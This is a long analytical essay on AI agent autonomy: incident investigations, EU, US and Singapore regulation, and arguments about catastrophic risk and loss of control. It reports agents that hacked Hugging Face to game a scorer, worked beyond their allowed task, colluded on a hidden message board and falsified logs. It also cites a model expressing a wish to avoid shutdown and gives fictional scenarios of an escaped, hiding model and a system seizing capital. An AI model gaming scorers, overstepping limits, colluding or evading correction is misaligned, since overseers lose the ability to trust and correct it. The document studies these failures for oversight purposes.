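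An agent that thought the whole internet was part of the exercise would have misunderstood its situation, which is different from knowingly deceiving a real person. AISI reports mixed evidence on whether the agents thought this and can't yet say when they understood that their actions were real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these joined the attack.

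The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack took part, but most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched never appeared there.

The agents' written reasoning gave METR evidence about motives that their actions alone could not provide. METR had an AI model classify the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

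| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. The agents were trying to get it to pass them on tasks they could not complete properly. They expected the scorer to check their methods by reading records of their work, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

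Misreading the instructions probably does not explain most of this behavior. The task instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

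The test made the behaviour more likely. ExploitGym estimates that about 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. This helps explain when the agents cheated, but not what they were trying to achieve.

These agents were trying to get a passing score by any method that would work. That goal was not a subgoal of the assigned task, which ruled out other methods. An agent pursuing only the assigned task would have reported that it couldn't complete it as instructed. Training that rewards high scores could have produced this goal, much as it taught the grid controller to hold down the solar park's output, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

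Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest of the group, which is hard to explain as an attempt to pass. A few thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose, and others may have been obeying requests. These cases are still among the better evidence that agents can pursue aims nobody assigned to them, though they are weaker evidence that any agent considered its goals and decided to adopt a new one.

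METR's conclusions are less certain than they may appear from its numbers. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long records to analyse, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. The investigators did not have time to check the table of motives in detail. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were small experiments.

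### Telling the explanations apart

More incident counts would not settle these questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Such a list shows that these things happen, but not how often, unless we also know the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. It also doesn't show why the agents acted as they did.

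Researchers could learn more by repeating a test with one condition changed:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal of the assigned task | Cancel the task, or offer an easier permitted method | The agent stops, because the action no longer helps |
| Misread instruction | State clearly that the action is forbidden | The agent understands and stops |
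| Artefact of the test | Correct the prompt and make the task solvable | The behaviour becomes rare or disappears |
| Goal of the agent's own | Make all these changes, then try unrelated tasks | The agent keeps pursuing the same result, even at a cost to its assigned work |

None of these results would be conclusive by itself. An agent with a goal of its own might obey a clear prohibition because it expected someone to enforce it. An agent that kept working after a task was cancelled might have missed the message. Behaviour that persists across unrelated tasks is stronger evidence, since a habit or a badly worded prompt is less likely to produce it in all of them. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent's true goals should still predict its behaviour when its circumstances change.

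Outside researchers need substantial access to run such tests. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents.

### Tests for narrow agents

None of these studies tested a scheduling, grid or purchasing agent at work. The stock-trading simulation comes closest because its agents had a narrow job and a goal set by someone else, but they traded for a fictional fund. The agents in the two hacking incidents had far more freedom than a calendar agent needs. Negotiating agents exceeded their budgets in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but this does not show that they were pursuing a goal they were not given, since an agent can overspend by mistake.

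The same methods could work for narrow agents. The purchasing department could give its agent a history in which an earlier agent overpaid a favourite supplier, then check whether the current agent still chose the cheapest offer. The manager's IT department could count how often the calendar agent blocked out time that nobody had requested, and check whether it stopped when she told it to. To calculate a rate, the department would also need to record the total number of changes the agent made.

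The grid controller may be the easiest of the three to test. MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires researchers to try different behaviours in the agent's surroundings, which is impractical on the open internet. The controller's engineers, however, already have a complete simulation of its network and only a limited set of commands to consider. If somebody thought to separate sunshine from overloads, they could simulate thousands of sunny days without overloads and see whether the controller cut the solar park's output.

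## Autonomy in law, standards and regulation

When laws and standards mention autonomy, they nearly always mean how far a system works without people, not what its goals are. Depending on the text, the word can help define what an AI system is, affect how closely people have to supervise one, or determine whether a weapon needs a special review.

### The OECD and EU definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The revised definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A separate sentence adds that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The OECD's explanatory memorandum describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after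 people delegate work to it.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses much of the same wording but makes autonomy part of the test for what counts as an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025, treat human involvement and intervention as central to the concept.

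This is close to operational autonomy, although it depends on a system's design and not on how people use the system. A system can qualify without choosing its own goals.

Another part of the Act's definition deals with goals, covering systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". According to the guidelines, a developer encodes explicit objectives directly, while implicit ones may arise from training data and people may have to deduce them from the system's behaviour. The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. The intended purpose of the controller that learned to hold down a solar park's output is to relieve overloads, but its implicit objective is different. That mismatch would not make it any more autonomous in the Act's sense.

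### Why the definition sorts few systems

A system fails the autonomy test only if people operate it entirely by hand. The guidelines give the example of a system that needs a person to enter its inputs but then produces an output by itself, which is independent enough to pass. A chatbot that answers one question at a time therefore passes, as does an agent that works all night. The test also can't distinguish a calendar agent that asks before moving a meeting from one that moves it without asking.

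The definition also requires the ability to infer, which excludes more systems. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably excludes the protective relay and the nightly expense script, even though both run with nobody present. The chatbot counts as an AI system under the Act, although it depends on a person for every question.

The guidelines leave some cases unclear, such as GridOptions, the Dutch tool for choosing substation arrangements, which uses search and optimisation but no trained model. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

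If the Act set a high threshold for autonomy, a company could avoid it by having a person click "approve". But software that ranks job applicants can treat people unfairly even if a recruiter confirms every ranking. The low threshold therefore brings a wide range of systems under the definition, and other provisions determine which of them are subject to duties. The Commission expects that the Act will impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems.

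### Where autonomy affects duties in the EU

The strictest duties for systems in ordinary use apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. This classification depends mainly on a system's purpose. One high-risk category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The grid controller would probably belong to this category if the network were in the EU, and a tool that only advised operators might too. The calendar and purchasing agents almost certainly would not, however independently they worked. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification.

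Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an output too readily because a machine produced it.

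Article 14 generally leaves open how people should do this. The main exception is remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The reference to autonomy is slightly circular, because adding human oversight can reduce a system's autonomy. Suppose the network company decides that its controller is so autonomous that an operator must approve each command. Requiring approval makes the controller much less autonomous, which might seem to justify lighter oversight. The company can avoid this circularity by assessing how the controller would behave without human oversight before choosing safeguards. For the fastest decisions, those safeguards will have to be mostly limits built into the equipment.

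These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products. A network company that starts using a controller in late 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 14 yet. The Act also exempts many systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

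The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different products, also refer to autonomy. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is the model's capabilities, including its "level of autonomy", its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can access. Providers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

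In this context, autonomy has to mean something closer to capability. A model has no approval checkpoints until someone builds it into a product, so the Commission can't assess how much humans will be involved when it is used. A test of how long a task the model can complete alone would be more relevant. The Act provides no scale for measuring autonomy. Autonomy will also rarely determine whether a model is designated, because the Act already presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has the high-impact capabilities that lead to designation.

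### Autonomy by function in US weapons policy

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Under this definition, a missile that steers itself for an hour without human contact is still semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target. A ship's gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles is autonomous even if a sailor is watching and can stop it. People have decided what kinds of target the gun should look for, so it does not form its own goals when it selects one.

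Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. Some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast attacks are exempt because people may react too slowly, much as power companies let relays act alone. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require someone to approve every shot.

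Defining autonomy by function would work for civilian agents too. A purchasing department could call its agent autonomous only if the agent can choose a supplier and commit money without further human intervention. Placing one large order alone would be enough, but an agent that negotiated for weeks would not qualify if a person had to sign the order. The department would no longer have to average the agent's autonomy over hundreds of harmless messages and one expensive decision, but it would have to decide in advance which functions mattered.

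### Guidance written for agents

Singapore announced a framework specifically for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency for information and media.

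IMDA's framework separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how much people are involved. The framework adapts Feng and colleagues' five user roles into four levels. At the lowest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its work afterwards.

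In risk assessment, IMDA treats autonomy as a factor that makes mistakes more likely. Their severity depends on other factors, including what the agent can change and whether anyone can reverse those changes. An agent with little autonomy can therefore still be dangerous if it controls something important.

IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint. They might apply to the three example agents as follows:

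| Kind of action | Calendar agent | Grid controller | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Cancels a meeting with a regulator | Cuts off power to a district | Signs a year-long contract |
| Irreversible | Emails a client | Uses up a battery's emergency reserve | Pays a supplier |
| Unusual | Moves 30 meetings in a day | Opens a switch it has never used | Chooses a supplier that charges twice the normal price |
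| Defined by the user | Books anything on a Friday afternoon | Changes a power station's output by over 50 megawatts | Places an order above $1,000 |

Applying the second row literally would be a nuisance for the calendar agent's manager, who might have to approve every invitation because IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible. Elsewhere, IMDA uses scheduling as an example of an easily reversed action, since the agent can reschedule. Both descriptions are reasonable, because moving a meeting doesn't unsend the email about it. The manager would do better to require approval only for messages that could cause real trouble.

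One of IMDA's case studies shows this sort of distinction at Dayos, a business software company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos based these groups on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The company reports lower software costs, but the case study includes no error rates.

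IMDA also suggests that systems refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. This suits the purchasing agent, since a late order usually does less harm than a bad contract. Refusing by default could be dangerous for the grid controller, however, because it can't delay its response to an overload.

American guidance is less developed. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions" but sets out no levels or thresholds. It covers industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research into security and identity. NIST's own guidelines will be voluntary. In the initiative's first months, NIST asked for comments on agent security and on a paper about identity and authorisation.

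This work is mainly about permission. A good identity standard could let a supplier check whether a purchasing agent represents the manufacturer and has authority to buy, but not whether anyone at the manufacturer reviews the agent's offers.

Other regulators have begun to publish guidance on agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports on a note about agents and data protection from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and mentions commentary from its counterparts in Britain and Spain.

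### Certificates of autonomy

None of these texts gives outsiders an easy way to find out how autonomous a particular agent is. For this purpose, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that would each set the highest level, from 1 to 5, at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue the certificates. This could be a government agency such as AISI, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would provide a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent will not operate above a certain level of autonomy. The idea comes from safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe for a particular use. The issuing body would test the agent and either grant the certificate or ask for changes.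 The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment.

Other developers could check the certificate before connecting their own agents, which might prevent some basic design mistakes. For instance, a system with only Level 1 agents would get nothing done because each would be waiting for instructions.

User settings are a serious problem for this scheme. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval before every action and receives a Level 2 certificate. Its user then turns on automatic approval, as many experienced users of Claude Code do. The agent can now complete whole tasks without contacting anyone, but it still holds a Level 2 certificate.

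When a user changes an agent's settings, its autonomy certificate becomes invalid if the settings are part of what the issuer certified, and inaccurate for that user if they aren't. The issuer could certify the highest autonomy level that any combination of settings allows, but then an agent with cautious defaults would get the same certificate as one without them. The developer could lock the settings, which would make the certificate reliable but the agent less useful.

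A more practical solution might be to certify a few fixed configurations and have the software show which one is active. The number would have to be small because four on/off settings already produce 16 combinations, and the issuer would need to retest each one whenever the agent changed substantially.

An agent can also exceed its certified level without any change of settings if its user stops reading its requests. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem at Level 4, where the user's main job is to approve. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might exploit this inattention to gradually get risky actions approved.

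Because Feng and colleagues count AI systems as users, a certificate would also need to record separately whether a person was involved.

### Whether the law should require approval

Anthropic thinks it is too early for rules that prescribe how people must interact with agents. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its view, the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

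Some organizations want a person to decide before an agent does anything consequential. IMDA recommends this for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and NERC wants grid operators to have the final input. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

Neither Anthropic nor IMDA favors requiring continuous human oversight of every agent. IMDA considers it impractical at scale and warns that constant approval requests can lead to alert fatigue. The main disagreement is over whether the law should require human approval for a limited set of important actions.

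Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells models and agents, and compulsory approvals would make them slower to use. This is a reason to examine its evidence carefully, but its objection to requiring approval for everything is still sound. IMDA isn't entirely detached either, since its framework is meant to help companies adopt agents and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

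Anthropic's evidence only partly supports its advice. In its study, experienced users approved fewer individual actions and interrupted the agent more often. The study did not compare how many harmful mistakes got through under each kind of supervision, so it cannot show that approvals add little safety. The Claude Code data also come mostly from software work, where mistakes are easier to catch. Monitoring is a poor substitute for approval when nobody can undo the action, as when the purchasing agent accepts a bad offer.

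Anthropic's own figures suggest that requiring approval only for irreversible tool calls would not be a large burden. Claude judged 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample to be irreversible, so an agent that made 1,000 calls would need about eight approvals. If a proper check takes two minutes, those approvals would take 16 minutes, while checking every call would take over 33 hours. The share would be higher for an agent that mainly sent emails or made payments, and Claude's estimate may be inaccurate.

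A narrower rule would still need a workable definition of a consequential action. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not be able to identify such actions reliably. A fixed list of them would be easier to enforce but easier to evade. If the law required approval for orders above $10,000, an agent could spend $90,000 in ten orders of $9,000 without approval.

The rule would also have to specify how much one approval covers. In Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, permission to edit files lasts for a session, while approval of a command can apply to a whole project. The software prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious. A law that required only "human approval" might allow one approval to cover months of work.

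Regulators can check for a missing approval signature more easily than they can judge whether someone was monitoring an agent effectively. But a signature doesn't show whether the signer properly reviewed the action, so IMDA advises organisations to track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond.

Requiring approval makes sense when an action could do serious harm, is hard to reverse, and leaves enough time for someone to check it. A large purchase usually meets all three conditions. Moving an internal meeting meets at most two. When the grid controller has to relieve an overload, there may be no time for a check, so a regulator could instead require the company to test the limits on the controller's commands and show that separate equipment enforces them.

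## Autonomy in arguments about catastrophic risk

While regulators mostly want to know how closely people supervise an agent, writers on catastrophic risk worry that people could lose control of AI systems altogether. These writers use "autonomy" in two arguments. In the argument from ceded control, harm grows as people hand over more decisions. In the argument from conflicting aims, a system causes catastrophe by pursuing something its principals don't want and resisting their attempts to stop it.

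Evidence for the argument from ceded control may not support the argument from conflicting aims, or vice versa, because the first is about operational autonomy and the second is about the goals a system pursues.

### The argument from ceded control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give the best-known version. Its premises are roughly these:

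1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up.
2. The models inside agents make mistakes, and outsiders can hijack them.
3. With less human control, these failures spread further before anyone corrects them.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would make up for the added risk.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They accept semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

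To support this, they collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, news and marketing, and examined how autonomy affects values such as privacy and safety. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy, while for efficiency both risks and benefits grow. They reached these findings by reasoning and did not measure how often agents cause harm at each level of autonomy. Their argument is most convincing when comparing the same job under closer and looser supervision. The link between autonomy and risk is weaker across different jobs, since automatic meeting reminders scored high for autonomy and low for risk in Anthropic's ratings.

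The definition of a fully autonomous agent on Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale is also a problem, because it depends more on the agent's tools than on how much people are involved. An agent reaches the top level when it can write and run new code beyond limits that people set beforehand. The grid controller cannot write code, so it would rank below the top even if it ran for months with nobody watching.

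Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, make a similar argument about agency. They identify four characteristics that increase it, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, or how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
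- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions build on one another over time

Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in this sense, but they have no agency because they work within strict limits and affect only the product they are making. On this account, removing the human supervisor is most worrying when the system also has a lot of freedom in how it pursues a long-term goal.

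### Two market failures in which no system formed a goal

Automated trading has caused large losses without any program forming its own goals, so financial markets are a test case for the argument from ceded control.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of US share prices, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. US regulators later traced this "flash crash" to one investor's sale of 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows an index of large US companies. Professional Adviser's *'Flash crash' started by single trade of index futures* values the sale at $4.1 billion.

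According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader sold the contracts using a program that fed in orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took only 20 minutes. The trader could instead have sold the contracts as a single block, given the job to a broker or managed the sale personally.

Under this rule, the amount the program tried to sell depended on how much other traders bought and sold. If they exchanged 40,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 3,600 in the next. If they then doubled the volume by quickly reselling contracts to one another, it would try to sell 7,200, even if nobody new wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did resell. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they built up a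 net holding of about 3,300 contracts and then "aggressively" sold about 2,000 of them in three minutes.

The other case involved a single firm, Knight Capital, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, Knight had left an unused function in the software that sent its customers' orders to the market. After Knight deployed new code incorrectly, some orders triggered the old function, and the software no longer detected when it had filled an order. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and traded over 397 million shares. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

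Neither program had much operational autonomy, because fixed rules determined nearly everything it did, as with a protective relay. Other factors did much of the damage:

| Factor | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes | Over 4 million orders in 45 minutes |
| Reach | A $4.1 billion sale in a major market | Several billion dollars in unwanted holdings |
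| Coupling with other systems | Other programs' trading affected the speed of the sale and added to the selling | Less important, since the fault was in Knight's own software |
| Irreversibility | The index soon recovered | Knight could not recover its loss |

A simple formula shows how some of these factors combine:

loss ≈ actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the system × lasting loss per action.

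Knight's software sent about 89,000 orders a minute for 45 minutes and lost an average of about $115 per order, or roughly $460 million in total. At the same averages, the loss would have been about $51 million if someone had stopped the software after five minutes. If it had run for the full 45 minutes but sent only ten orders a minute, the loss would have been about $52,000.

The factors that determine the loss multiply, so halving any one of them halves the total. This makes it impossible to say what percentage of the loss was due to the lack of human control. Human control mainly affects how long it takes someone to stop the system, and that delay matters far more when the system is fast and its actions are hard to undo.

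These cases support the premise that failures spread further when nobody corrects them in time. But they are weak evidence that greater autonomy makes a system more dangerous, because the programs had so little discretion. A program with more discretion might have detected the price collapse and paused the sale, or it might have lost money in a different way.

### How human involvement can add errors

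People also contributed to Knight's loss. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and no other technician checked, as Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the view that AI systems could help counterbalance human errors and irrationality. They also note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent but not agents.

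Human review can make results worse. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are mistakes. A reviewer corrects 80 of the mistakes but also changes 2% of the 9,900 good actions into bad ones, which adds 198 mistakes. The total rises from 100 to 218. If the reviewer still corrects 80 mistakes, review reduces the total only when the reviewer spoils fewer than about 0.8% of the good actions.

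But not all mistakes are equally serious. If each of the agent's mistakes costs $10,000 and each of the reviewer's costs $100, review cuts the total cost from $1 million to about $220,000, even though it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

The power to refuse an action is often safer than the power to change it, because a wrong refusal may only cause a delay. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm, which they date to 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. In that situation, a person who insisted on checking first could prevent an irreversible mistake. Refusal is less safe when the delay itself can do harm, as when waiting to check an overloaded power line may cause a blackout.

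The risk of human error is therefore a better argument against requiring approval everywhere than against requiring it for a few dangerous actions.

### The argument from conflicting aims

Most discussion of AI catastrophe beyond deliberate misuse concerns a different danger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe it as the possibility that autonomous systems with the wrong aims act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. The argument needs at least four premises:

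1. An AI system pursues an aim that conflicts with what its principals want.
2. Gaining power or avoiding shutdown would help it to achieve that aim, so it tries to do so.
3. It is capable enough to succeed against human resistance.
4. People do not find out, or cannot respond, in time.

The second premise relies on the idea of a convergent instrumental goal, a subgoal that would help with a wide range of final goals. Chan and colleagues give money as an example. They cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which further training by trial and error made a language model more likely to express such goals, including gaining wealth and persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues caution that expressing a desire to pursue a goal is different from pursuing it.

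Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) say in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that no existing software agent set its own goals without an overall goal from its developers. Even if that is still true, the premise about conflicting aims can hold, because the goal developers give an agent can conflict with what they wanted. In Chan and colleagues' example, developers trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

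The first premise now has some support from more capable systems, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to get passing scores by methods their instructions prohibited. The attack does not establish the rest of the argument, which requires a system that could gain lasting power over the people trying to stop it.

### Four systems that follow instructions

Four scenarios from an online discussion of AI risk, all set in 2028, show why it is hard to draw a line between a tool and an agent with its own aims:

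| Imagined system | Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Trading model at a financial firm | Trade using only the funds allocated to it | Trades ahead of the firm's customers and uses inside information |
| Planner for a hostile group | Plan how to force a prisoner's release, and present the plan before acting | Arranges the abduction of a stranger as a trial run |
| Model in a laboratory safety test | Build an autonomous version of itself | Escapes to an outside network, hides and gathers resources |
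| Self-directed business system | Become self-aware and choose its own goals | Stops consulting its makers and gains control of almost all the world's capital |

Each system is carrying out an instruction, at least on some reading. The trading model chooses only the means, which are illegal. The planner adds a trial run, a subgoal the group never requested. The escaped model has to work out what an autonomous AI would do, and concludes that it must be malevolent because people widely regard such systems as unwise. The business system forms its own goals, but only because its makers told it to.

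On this view, we learn little about risk by asking whether a system is "really" autonomous, because ordinary misuse and carelessness could produce any of these outcomes. The scenarios do show that a system can follow its instructions and still be dangerous, and that harm can continue after a system stops. For example, the hostile group shuts down its planner without knowing about the trial run, and the stranger stays locked in a room without food or water.

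The distinction is still useful, even though it isn't sharp. The trading firm could give its model clearer instructions or cut off its access to customer data. The makers of the business system no longer know how to send it instructions, and the escaped model is hiding from its developers. Correction has stopped working in both these cases, as the argument from conflicting aims requires. An agent's response to correction is therefore a better guide to this danger than the origin of its goal.

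The scenarios are also fiction, so they cannot show how likely such outcomes are. The last one includes no argument for its assumption that a system could acquire almost all capital unnoticed just by being faster and better coordinated than people.

### Losing control without an adversary

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system sought power. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army.

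If AI systems take over this work, people lose the influence that came with being needed. Deliberate forms of control also weaken. A strike achieves little if an employer can replace the strikers with software, and consumers who have lost their wages are less able to reward or punish companies through what they buy.

Competition could drive this process through many narrow decisions. Suppose a manufacturer lets its purchasing agent place orders without approval and cuts its costs by 2%. Its rivals do the same to keep up. Over the next ten years, the companies also hand hiring and investment decisions to agents, and lose the employees who used to make them. Each company can still withdraw any agent's authority, but one that does so alone will have higher costs and few people left who know how to do the work.

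Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system successfully follows its local goal and disobeys no one. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may remain wealthy but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people may struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and other resources.

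Gradual loss of control has no decisive moment, unlike a market crash or an AI takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and involving many agents, none of which causes a single defining event. There may be no obvious point to press an emergency stop.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and act together. They reply that companies profiting from AI could use their wealth to influence public opinion and regulation. Another objection is that governments could protect people from harmful economic changes. But if citizens came to depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes, the government would gain power over them. States funded by oil revenue are a partial parallel, since they tend to depend less on their citizens.

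Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts overstate technology's power over events. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that rapid change tends to provoke. People also respond to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it, and widespread fear of losing control to AI might likewise lead to a movement against AI.

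Jedlička's criticism is partly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and protest and explain how both might fail. But they don't show that either probably will. Jedlička's own view isn't very reassuring either, since he expects that conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

The argument also depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all kinds of work. Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A million agents that only reschedule meetings would not disempower anyone. How many narrow tasks people delegate matters less than whether they still have work that others need and decisions that others have to respect.

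### Thresholds for models and for deployments

These arguments imply a need for different safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, links agents' risks to how people use them. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, the report finds that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene, and that interactions between agents create further risks.

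Developers can instead use "autonomy" in their safety frameworks to describe what a model can do. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but capability thresholds remain convenient because a developer can apply them before deployment.

Capability thresholds suit the argument from conflicting aims, because that argument requires a system that can overcome human resistance. They are less useful against the dangers of ceding control. Knight's trading software could do little except send orders, so it would have passed any test for dangerous capabilities.

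Chan and colleagues suggest a threshold that depends partly on how a system is used. Systems above a certain degree of agency could be forbidden in sectors such as energy, finance and the military. Because their concept of agency includes directness of impact, a model might be allowed in those sectors only if a person approves its actions. They do not say how to measure agency or where to set the limit.

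A threshold based on deployment would need to apply to a particular agent in a particular setting. One possible measure is the most damage it could do before anyone stopped it:

exposure = greatest possible loss per minute × minutes needed to notice and stop the agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent can place ten orders a minute, each worth up to $1,000, and staff need 30 minutes to notice a fault and halt the agent. Its exposure is $300,000. If the limit is $50,000, the department could meet it without changing the model's capability, either by restricting the agent to one order a minute, which reduces its exposure to $30,000, or by having the ordering software stop all purchases once they total $50,000.

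The stopping time would have to be measured in drills, not taken from the company's written procedures. Some losses can't sensibly be priced, so a network company might instead limit how many customers its grid controller could disconnect before an operator or separate equipment intervened.

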